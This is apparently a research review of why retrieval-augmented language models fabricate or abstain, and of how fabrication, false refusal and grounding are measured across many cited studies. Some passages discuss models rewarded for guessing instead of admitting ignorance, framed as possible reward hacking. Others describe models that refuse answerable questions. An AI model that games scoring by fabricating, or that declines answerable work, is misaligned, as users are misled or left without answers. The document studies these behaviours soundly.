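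Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. A later version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on how a safeguard against wrong answers affects accuracy. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions with and without the safeguard, which had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models as well, so a developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the one with the safeguard.

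Kalai and colleagues argue that retrieval does not remove this incentive, because the proof does not depend on how the model arrives at its answer. When a search finds no answer, a guess may still earn the point.

However, the proof assumes that abstaining never earns the point, which is false for tests built around unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, an empty output gets full marks when the paragraph has no answer. If a model's best span has a 30% chance of being correct and there is a 60% chance that no answer exists, abstaining has the higher expected score. The argument therefore applies to RAG only to the extent that developers train and choose their models using general accuracy tests rather than tests like SQuAD 2.0.

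It is also an argument about which behaviour would be rewarded, not a measurement of what training did. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". The experiment in *Nature* shows that accuracy scores penalise a safeguard, but not that a model trained under different scoring would fabricate less.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model may fabricate because it cannot retrieve a fact or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. The paper proposes comparing unanswerable questions with questions about real but obscure things. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply looks different.

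*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument altogether, on the grounds that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, incentives can change the style of what the model generates, but not whether it generates something. This describes the mechanics correctly, but an abstention is also a series of tokens, and training can make those tokens more probable.

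### Parametric knowledge in the gap

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, measured how much difference such training makes. They gave models a question with a single passage that was "relevant", "distracting" or "random". A relevant passage contained the answer or part of the support for it. A distracting passage was similar in meaning to the question but did not help answer it. A random passage came from the search results for a different question. They labelled a question "easy" for a model that could answer it without any passage, and "hard" otherwise.

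The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B has been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. Given a random passage, it still correctly answered 89.4% of the easy questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. The passage could hardly have supplied those answers, so they must have come from parametric knowledge. On the hard questions, the model gave a wrong answer 65.4% of the time. Its unsupported answers were therefore true where training had covered the fact, and mostly false where it had not.

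The instruction-tuned version abstained on nearly all of these questions, both easy and hard. This is strong evidence that training can change more than the style of a reply. Yeh and Li count the abstentions on easy questions as a loss, because the model could have answered from memory. But those abstentions are correct in a system that is supposed to answer only from its documents.

Yeh and Li also looked for the competition between memory and passages inside the models. They used hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. The final layer's state at the last token of the prompt determines the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They compared this state with and without a passage:

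- A random passage moved the state a long way in the instruction-tuned models, and large moves tended to go with abstention.
- A relevant passage moved it only a little, even on hard questions, where the model needed the passage most.
- In the later layers, parametric knowledge had a growing influence, which limited the effect of the passage.

Yeh and Li conclude that relevant passages mostly confirm what a model has already learned, and often fail to change its answer when it has learned too little. Even with a relevant passage, the instruction-tuned Gemma was wrong on 27.8% of hard questions.

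The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The distance between two hidden states does not show what information has changed, and a small change might be enough to swap one name for another. Some of the relevant passages also gave only partial support, so some of those wrong answers may reflect insufficient context rather than a failure to use the passage. Yeh and Li cite an earlier study by Wadhwa and colleagues (2024), which found that models rely heavily on the passage when it is relevant. The two findings are compatible if parametric knowledge matters most when the passages lack the needed information, as they do when a question is unanswerable.

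### Familiar names and related passages

Research on model internals suggests that a model answers from parametric knowledge when the name in the question is familiar, even if it lacks the specific fact. Parametric knowledge would do less harm if the model answered from it only when it held that fact.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many separate features. Some features were active when the model could recall facts about a name, and others when it could not. Changing the strength of these features could make the chat version decline questions about well-known names or invent details about unknown ones, which shows that the features help cause the behaviour.

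*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

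The model also made this mistake without any intervention when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that the familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline, even though it could not recall the fact it needed. This is like a near-miss question, except that the answer is missing from the model's memory instead of from a set of passages.

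The effect of a familiar name can be hard to separate from the effects of a question's other properties, such as its wording. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) therefore kept the wording fixed and changed only the entity, for example by asking for the capitals of different countries. The paper reports how well different signals separated entities familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones, with 0.5 being chance. For capitals, features inside Gemma 2 2B scored 0.978, and the model's confidence in its output scored 0.552. The internal features still scored 0.96 on a subset where a measure of the entities' prominence was no better than chance, so they do not just reflect prominence.

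None of these experiments supplied passages, which limits what they explain about RAG. A model's familiarity with a name is weak evidence that a passage contains a particular fact, such as the value for copper horse armor. Conversely, a company's documents may fully describe a product that no model encountered in training, and a good system should answer despite the unfamiliar name. The experiments do not show whether reading about a name in a passage activates the same features as having learned it in training.

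Yeh and Li's comparison does include passages, and it supports the same conclusion. On hard questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma gave wrong answers 1.9% of the time with a random passage and 25.1% of the time with a distracting one. Neither kind of passage helped to answer the question, but the distracting passage was on the right subject, and this made a wrong answer about 13 times as likely. Distracting passages also moved the hidden states less than random ones did, which fits this pattern.

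Familiarity is only one explanation for that difference. A passage on the right subject is more likely to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as the 7 points for golden horse armor, and the model may have copied it. Telling these explanations apart would require related passages that contain nothing of the type the question asks for, as in the ACE-whQA dataset for extractive models.

### An answerability signal in the hidden states

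Several studies suggest that when a model writes an unsupported answer, something inside it often does distinguish the question from an answerable one. According to Wagner's summary, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that models gave overconfident answers to unanswerable questions while their hidden states encoded that the questions were unanswerable. Wagner also describes a study by Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) that found a single direction in the hidden states that tracked answerability across four datasets of questions with passages. Moving the states along this direction changed how often the models abstained.

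The most detailed test with retrieved documents is by Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*. They took 2,391 questions from three existing datasets and made three versions of each, always with five documents:

- In the answerable version, one document contained the answer and four did not.
- In the unanswerable version, none of the five contained it.
- In the conflicting version, two documents gave different answers.

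They replaced all real names with invented ones so that a model could not score well by recalling the true answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the versions using the model's internal values at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Across 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, the probe correctly classified 69% to 91% of the test examples, where chance is 33%. Two controls scored near chance, which suggests that the probe detected a real signal. A classifier that saw only the words of the question and documents reached 35.6%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 33.2%.

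For comparison, Huq and colleagues used four prompts to ask each model to answer, decline or report a conflict. Most models scored near chance, and the smaller models and those without instruction tuning tended to answer every question. For Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, the probe sorted 82% of examples correctly, but the model itself always gave an answer, even when the researchers pushed its hidden states towards refusal.

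Larger models could fail in the opposite way:

| Share of cases handled correctly | Answerable: prompts | Answerable: probe | Unanswerable: prompts | Unanswerable: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66% | 69% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 85% | 66% | 87% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 41% | 86% | 97% | 93% |

The prompt figures are averages over the four prompts. OLMo declined almost every unanswerable question but handled fewer than half of the answerable ones correctly. Its hidden states separated the two groups much better than its replies did. For GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, the best prompt matched the probe's overall accuracy of 82%. The gap between internal signal and behaviour therefore varies widely between models, and it may be small in models that reason before they answer.

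The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on about 5,000 labelled examples, while the prompts included none. A probe can succeed by combining information that is in the model but that the model never combines itself. So good accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model has reached a judgement and ignored it.

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Huq and colleagues copied the hidden state from an unanswerable example into an answerable one. The probe then usually classified the answerable example as unanswerable. The models' written replies also changed in most cases, but Huq and colleagues conclude that the signal does not fully explain what a model writes.

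The unanswerable versions may also be easier than real near-misses, because their documents were chosen from other questions in the dataset by word overlap rather than written to lack just one fact. On RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples, probes for four of the models reached 84% to 92% accuracy without further training. But their macro-F1, which weights the common and rare categories equally, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so the high accuracy comes largely from the common category. The signal also weakened as the prompt grew. Accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 84% with five documents to 72% with 20.

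### Uncertain answers and unanswerable questions

If hidden states are hard to use, a designer might make the system abstain when the model gives its answer a low probability, but that probability doesn't reliably show whether the question has an answer. If a passage gives the armor values in a badly formatted table, the model may split its probability between two rows even though the answer is there. With the copper question, it may give "7" a high probability because the page clearly lists that value for golden horse armor. A confidence threshold would then reject the answerable question and accept the unanswerable one.

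Wagner measured this difference on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions without passages. He divided the questions into those that a model answered correctly, those that were answerable but that it got wrong, and those that were unanswerable. For each question he recorded the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of its output tokens, and an answerability score that a probe read from its hidden states. The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale where higher means more confident or more answerable, were:

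| | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was higher for correct answers than for the rest, but it was no lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones that the model got wrong. The answerability score barely distinguished correct from wrong answers but clearly separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Four other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Even a classifier trained on output confidence scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, where 0.5 is chance. The scores for hidden states were 0.97 to 0.99.

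The near-perfect scores are due more to SelfAware than to the models. Its unanswerable questions are often philosophical, and a classifier given only the question's words scored 0.87. Wagner therefore used CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, the wording alone gave a score of only 0.59. Probes on the hidden states scored between 0.69 and 0.78, while output confidence was close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.58. The hidden states were still the better signal, but only a moderately reliable one.

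With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false assumptions. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The instruction made challenges more common but not much more accurate. Some premise denials may also arise this way.

Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions got the instruction. The model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. When he picked the same number of questions at random, the figures were 26% and 20%. The hidden states therefore held useful information that the prompt alone did not bring out.

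These results do not carry over directly to RAG, because they concern questions with false assumptions, and a near-miss question can be sound and lack an answer only in the passages provided. All five models were also small by current standards, and Wagner does not assume that the pattern holds for much larger ones.

### How well experiments support each cause

When a model is given passages, the best-supported cause of unsupported answers is related text, because Yeh and Li changed only the passage and saw wrong answers rise sharply. Their results also show directly that a base model answers from parametric knowledge when the passage is useless. How parametric knowledge and passages compete inside the model is less certain, since the evidence is mostly correlational.

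Experiments show that hidden states carry information about answerability, including when the question comes with documents. There is only partial evidence that models fabricate because they fail to use this information. There is good causal evidence that known-entity features affect whether a model answers, but it comes from questions without passages, so their role in RAG is inferred.

The role of grading is also inferred. The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, and developers have plausibly trained models towards it. To check this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they fabricate answers when the passages don't contain one.

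## How fabrication, refusal and grounding are measured

A test of a document-based system records whether the documents contain the answer to each question, and whether the system answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. This gives six possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
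| **Answerable (80)** | 60 | 8 | 12 |
| **Unanswerable (20)** | 3 | 5 | 12 |

The three correct answers to unanswerable questions are true but ungrounded. The system guessed them or took them from parametric knowledge. Four rates follow from the table:

- **Abstention rate on unanswerable questions:** 12/20, or 60%.
- **False refusal rate:** 12/80, or 15%.
- **Coverage:** the system answered 76 of the 100 questions, or 76%.
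- **Accuracy when answering:** 63 of those 76 answers were correct, or 83%.

Without the three ungrounded answers, the last figure would be 60/76, or 79%. That is the grounded accuracy if the passages support all 60 remaining correct answers.

Published rates with similar names can have different denominators. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that process images and text, calculates coverage and accuracy from answerable questions alone. In the example, this would raise coverage to 85% (68/80) and accuracy to 88% (60/68).

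The meaning of "answerable" can also vary, because the search may miss a passage in the documents that contains the answer. A test of the answering component should therefore judge answerability by the passages supplied to it, and a test of the whole system should judge it by the full set of documents.

### Why one abstention rate is not enough

A system that abstains on everything has a perfect abstention rate on unanswerable questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, show how close a real model can come to this. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each in two versions. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong option. Both included the option "I abstain from answering", and the models received no passages.

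| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |

Astra abstained nearly as often when the correct answer was there as when it was removed, so it is misleading to judge it by the middle column alone, where it looks by far the most careful. Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic experts reviewed them, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

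The same problem also arises when models receive passages. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B did so on almost the same share of unanswerable questions, 60.0% and 59.3%. But Phi-4 was the better of the two because it falsely refused 18.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 27.0% for Qwen3 14B.

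### Deciding whether an answer is correct

F1, the word-overlap score that SQuAD uses, combines precision (here, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a user asking where the band One Direction are from. The reference answer is "London, England". The reply "One Direction are from London, England" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/6, so its F1 is 0.5. An extractive system returning just "London, England" would score 1 for the same information.

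This penalty for length is large. Annotators in that study accepted 961 of 1,200 replies from four generative models as correct, yet the median F1 of the accepted replies was 0.33. Recall alone agreed with the annotators better than F1 did, and using it could reverse a ranking. On questions from Google users, a model trained to give short answers in the dataset's style scored 53.9 on F1 against 9.8 for Llama 2, but 54.5 on recall against 59.3 for Llama 2. An F1 comparison between an extractive and a generative system therefore partly measures the length of their answers.

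Recall has the opposite bias, because extra words do not lower the score. String matching has the same problem, because it accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. Suppose a player asks about golden horse armor and the reference answer is "7". The reply "Horse armor gives 3, 5 or 7 points" passes, although it does not specify which value is right. The reply "One kind gives 7 points, but the pages do not say which" also passes, although it is an abstention. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) avoids this by using software without access to the reference to reduce every long or list-like answer to a short one, and then requiring a strict match.

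None of these measures shows where a correct answer came from. In a contest on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that strong models without added constraints tended to score higher on similarity to the reference answers, because they drew on knowledge stored in their parameters rather than on the retrieved text.

Many tests now use a language model to judge the answers instead. A judge can accept a paraphrase, and in the 2023 comparison GPT-4's judgements correlated with the annotators' at 0.67, against 0.60 for recall and 0.47 for F1. But judges may favour long answers too. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 were less likely to give low scores as answers grew longer, while human raters showed no such pattern. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) tests the judges themselves, with 144 small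 cases covering seven ways a generated answer can fail. Existing evaluation tools often missed important failures, even with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Deciding whether the passages support an answer

Faithfulness scores measure grounding directly. In *Ragas* (2023), a language model splits the answer into separate statements and checks each one against the passages. The score is

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

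The copper horse armor question shows what this formula leaves out. Suppose again that the passages list 3 points for leather, 5 for iron and 7 for gold but do not mention copper.

| Reply | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| "Golden horse armor gives 7 points." | 1/1 = 1 |
| "Copper horse armor gives 7 points." | 0/1 = 0 |
| "Copper horse armor gives 7 points. Golden gives 7, iron 5 and leather 3." | 3/4 = 0.75 |
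| "The passages do not say." | 0/0 if the model finds no statements in it |

The first reply gets the maximum score without answering the question. The third contains the same fabrication as the second, but three copied facts raise its score to 0.75. The correct response, an abstention, may have no score.

An extractive system should always score close to 1, even when the span it copies does not answer the question. Simpler measures have the same weakness. One such measure, from the 2023 comparison, is the share of a reply's words that occur in the passage. Any copied span scores 1, and the fabrication "Copper horse armor gives 7 points" scores 5/6 because only "copper" is missing from the passage. This measure had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements of support, and GPT-4 as a judge had an only slightly higher correlation of 0.55.

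*Ragas* separately scores whether an answer addresses the question, regardless of whether the answer is true. The reply about golden armor should lose points on this score, but the false reply about copper should not. To use the faithfulness and relevance scores together, a tester has to combine them for each answer. If 80% of answers are faithful and 80% are relevant, anywhere from 60% to 80% could be both.

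*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc and Ribeiro, 2025) gives an answer credit only for support from passages that annotators marked as relevant to the question. No model tested scored above 60%. When none of the passages was relevant, the best model abstained only 31% of the time.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

One remedy for the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues traced to accuracy scores, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0, the average score is

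*Q* = P(correct) − *k* × P(wrong)

where P(correct) and P(wrong) are shares of all questions. Suppose a system's answer to one question has a probability *p* of being correct. Answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better only if

*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

The break-even confidence is 50% for *k* = 1, 80% for *k* = 4 and 90% for *k* = 9. A designer can choose *k* by asking how many correct answers would make up for one wrong one. *k* should be high for questions about drug doses. A designer could also tune the threshold of an extractive system to maximise *Q* instead of F1.

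Benchmarks differ in how confident a system should be before it answers. *CRAG* (2024) gives 1 point for a perfect answer, half a point for one with minor harmless errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A system that expects its answers to be either perfect or incorrect should therefore answer when it is more than 50% confident. The grading instructions in *RAGtifier* (2025), for a RAG competition, give up to 2 points for a correct answer and deduct 1 for a wrong one, which lowers the break-even confidence to 1/3. The instructions include a separate score for support from the passages, so a system could earn full marks for correctness with an ungrounded answer.

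A system can follow such a rule only if it can estimate its chance of being right. Pham Van and Tran trained a component to do this. On one test, its estimates averaged 49%, but only 18% of the answers were right.

That test also shows how much *Q* depends on the mix of questions. In 89% of the cases, the supplied document contained altered facts. Among systems based on Llama 3.1 8B, GenRead, which ignores the document and answers from the model's own knowledge, had the highest score at *k* = 1. It abstained on 61.9% of questions, answered 14.3% correctly and got 23.8% wrong, for a *Q* of −0.095. An ordinary system that read the documents scored −0.402. If half of the documents had been unaltered, the ordinary system would have scored 0.101 and GenRead −0.093. A single total is therefore a poor guide to performance in a deployment with a different mix, and testers should report each group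 of questions separately.

### A test of three commercial systems

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied the penalty score to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test, SimpleQA-Verified, and collected one web page for each. They found that the collection lacked the answers to 18 questions and kept these as a test of abstention. They then uploaded the same pages to each product and asked every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product on absent answers. GPT-5.4 without any documents served as a baseline.

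A small language model sorted the replies into answers and abstentions. Three larger models from different companies then graded the answers by majority vote, with the product names hidden. All three agreed in 98.9% of cases. The main results use *k* = 4. In *Q*, any answer to one of the 18 questions counts as wrong, even if it is true.

| | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
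| Underlying model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| Correct, share of all trials | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Abstentions, share of all trials | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| Absent answers: trials answered | 22.2% (12 of 54) | 98.1% (53 of 54) | 16.7% (9 of 54) | – |
| True answers among these | 6 | 33 | 6 | – |
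| *Q* at *k* = 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 | −1.933 |

The three products had nearly the same accuracy when they answered, but in trials where the answer was absent, Google's almost never abstained, while the other two did so far more often.

Google's *Q* can be recomputed from the table. The product was correct in 96.8% of trials and abstained in 0.2%, so it was wrong in 3.0%, which gives 0.968 − 4 × 0.030 = 0.848. But 33 of the correct answers were to questions that the documents did not answer. Scoring these as −4 instead of +1 lowers *Q* by 33 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.055, to the reported 0.793.

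This adjustment affects the ranking. Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's product came first at every penalty they tried from *k* = 1 to *k* = 9, while Google's fell from second place to last of the three at *k* = 9. Without the adjustment, the same calculation puts Google's product first at *k* = 1, by 0.938 to 0.929, and keeps it ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at *k* = 9, by about 0.70 to 0.66. These rankings therefore depend on 18 questions and on the decision to penalize a true but ungrounded answer as heavily as a false one.

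That decision is reasonable because Google's product was wrong in 20 of its 53 answers to absent questions (38%), compared with about 2.4% of its other answers. The questions concern public facts, which a model may have learned in training. That knowledge would be right less often for questions about a company's private documents, so relying on it would probably produce more fabrications. Although Do Rosario and colleagues expect this, they did not test it.

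CustomGPT.ai's product had the opposite problem, abstaining in 289 (about 10%) of the trials where the collection contained the answer. In 258 of these, its reply had no citations, which the team takes as a sign that the search found nothing. If so, most of these abstentions were search failures, not false refusals by the answering component. But the missing citations are weak evidence, because a reply that declines to answer may cite nothing even if the search found something.

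Eighteen questions is a small sample, and asking each one three times does not make 54 independent tests. The gap between Google's product and the others is far too large to be chance. The other two differ by only one question, three versus four, which is too little to rank them.

The results also call for some caution because the authors were testing their own product, CustomGPT.ai. It had the lowest rate of answering absent questions, a measure they list among their own contributions. However, it did not lead on *Q*, and they released every reply and verdict for others to check. The prompts also put it at a disadvantage, since OpenAI's and Google's included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer and CustomGPT.ai's did not.

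### Making questions unanswerable

Do Rosario and colleagues found their 18 questions by accident. Most tests need hundreds of unanswerable questions, so researchers make them, usually by altering answerable ones. For example, they could start with the question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?", which needs one passage for his name and another for his year of birth. Chen and colleagues compare the first three methods below.

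| Method | Example | What may give the label away |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the passage with the year of birth | The unanswerable version has fewer passages |
| Substitution | Replace it with a passage about the film's award | The new passage fits the question less well |
| Question swap | Keep both passages but ask where he was born | The wording of the new question |
| Newer facts | Ask about something that happened after the documents were written | A name that appears nowhere in the documents |

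Thakur and colleagues used newer facts for their *Minecraft* questions. Peng and colleagues automated this method in their UAEval4RAG framework. Software extracts key phrases from a document collection and searches recent news for articles about them. A language model writes a question and answer from each article. The software then retrieves the most relevant passages from the original collection, and a language model checks that none of them contains the answer. If the search misses a passage that contains the answer, the question will wrongly count as unanswerable.

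UAEval4RAG also generates five other kinds of request that a system should not simply answer. For each of the six categories, a language model judges whether the response was acceptable. The table shows the share of acceptable responses from two 2024 models on documents from TriviaQA.

| Category | Example or description | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?", with no place named | 17% | 30% |
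| False presupposition | The opening date of a Disney resort that does not exist | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46% | 79% |
| Modality-limited | Asking a text-only system for a photo | 32% | 88% |
| Safety-concerned | A request that could cause harm if fulfilled | 58% | 76% |
| Out-of-database | A question on the right topic whose answer is missing | 81% | 95% |
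| **All six** | | **52.5%** | **77.0%** |

The average is a poor guide to fabrication because only the out-of-database category consists of questions whose answer is missing. GPT-4o's average of 52.5% combines a fairly good result on out-of-database questions with a very poor one on underspecified requests. The average also doesn't measure abstention alone, since a clarifying question or a balanced answer is also acceptable for an underspecified request.

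Using a language model as the judge is another source of error. On 150 responses, the acceptability labels from three language models matched those of the human reviewers 81% to 84% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two systems is weak evidence that one is better.

Peng and colleagues calculate a joint score as 0.7 × the correctness rate on answerable questions + 0.3 × the acceptable-response rate on unanswerable requests, though they let users choose the weights. GPT-4o's rates were 84.8% and 52.5%, so its joint score is 0.7 × 84.8 + 0.3 × 52.5 = 75.1. With these weights, a system that answered every answerable question correctly but handled every unanswerable request unacceptably would still score 70.

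### How construction gives away the label

A safeguard can do well on artificial unanswerable questions without checking for an answer if those questions differ from the answerable ones in some simpler way. For example, the word count that Chen and colleagues tried on SQuAD 2.0 appears excellent at detecting evidence when the test uses unrelated questions, but does little better than chance on near-misses.

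Chen and colleagues checked six datasets for four such cues: the number of passages, the wording of the question, the text of the passages, and word coverage. They calculated coverage as the share of the question's words found in the worst-matching passage, with rare words counting for more. They paired answerable and unanswerable examples from the same source and measured how often each cue ranked the answerable one higher, where 0.5 is chance.

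| Dataset | Method | Number of passages | Question alone | Passages alone | Word coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.939 |
| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.941 |
| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.524 |
| NeoQA | Deletion | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.489 |
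| IIRC | The dataset's own questions and passages | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.248 |

A value far below 0.5 also indicates a shortcut, because a classifier can reverse the ranking. On IIRC, a program that only counts passages would therefore appear to assess evidence well.

In HotpotQA, the number of passages can't be used to identify the unanswerable version of a question, since each substitution keeps it constant. But the passage that Chen and colleagues removed typically covered 44.8% of the question's weighted words, and the replacement only 4.6%, so a program can identify the unanswerable version by looking for a passage with unusually low coverage. Adding the same 20 extra passages to both versions hides this difference, and the score for word coverage falls from 0.941 to 0.510. A classifier that uses only the passages still scores 0.743, so other differences remain.

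Filtering does not fully solve the problem either. A language model wrote the unanswerable questions about new Wikipedia articles, often by swapping in a name that was absent from the passage. Chen and colleagues then removed the groups of questions that were easiest to classify from their wording, in three rounds. Classifying by wording alone still scored 0.656, and classifying by word coverage scored 0.939 because of the missing names.

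NeoQA comes closest to avoiding these cues. Its sets range from one passage to 120, so a set's size is a weak clue to whether an answer is missing. It also uses invented news events, so a model can't answer from parametric knowledge.

Such cues matter most for safeguards trained on similar questions, but they may also help a model that has only instructions. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the instructions that Joren and colleagues had written for judging whether context is sufficient. It scored 0.764 on HotpotQA overall and 0.709 on the 771 pairs with equal word coverage. On IIRC, its score fell from 0.813 to 0.774 when both versions had the same number of passages. The matched pairs may also be harder in other ways, so the cues may not explain the whole drop.

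## What retrieved passages do to a generative model's willingness to decline

Two studies compared how often language models abstain with and without retrieved passages, and their results appear to conflict. Joren and colleagues found that passages made models from 2024 abstain less. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 mostly newer models and found that passages made them abstain far more often on unanswerable questions.

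### The two experiments

Joren and colleagues used three public datasets. They took 452 questions from FreshQA, many with answers that change over time, along with web pages chosen by hand to support the answers. They also took 500 questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several passages. A language model graded each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

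| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The *Minecraft* benchmark of Thakur and colleagues has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, and a language model wrote them all the same way. The model first wrote a short scenario based on old wiki pages, such as a player riding a horse towards a fence gate. It then received a related passage and wrote a question about a fact stated in it. The passage came from the old wiki for answerable questions and from a page created later for unanswerable ones. A second model checked every question against the old wiki. The team also reviewed the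 unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones.

Thirteen of the 27 models can run with or without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"), so testing both settings gave 40 configurations. The main measure is the correct abstention rate, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model responds that it doesn't have the answer, without guessing or denying the question's premise. A language model labelled the replies, and on a sample of 70, its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 96% of the time.

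| Average over 40 configurations | No passages | Five passages | Up to two extra rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

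Five passages raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it significantly in none.

### Which questions the percentages cover

The two main results measure different things. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over all questions, including those the passages answered, on which a good system should abstain less once it has the passages. In FreshQA, for example, 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient, so a system that answered exactly when its context was sufficient would have abstained on only 22.6% of the questions.

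Their results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, show that a fall in abstention can be an improvement. With passages, its abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 29.8% to 11.8% and its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%, while its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%.

The same effect appears in the *Minecraft* results. Passages lowered abstention on answerable questions from 9.4% to 2.7% while raising it on unanswerable ones. Abstention over all 1,000 questions rose from about 12% to 19% because 30% of them were unanswerable. If only 10% had been unanswerable, abstention would have fallen from about 10% to 8% at the same rates. The two changes cancel out when about 15% of the questions are unanswerable.

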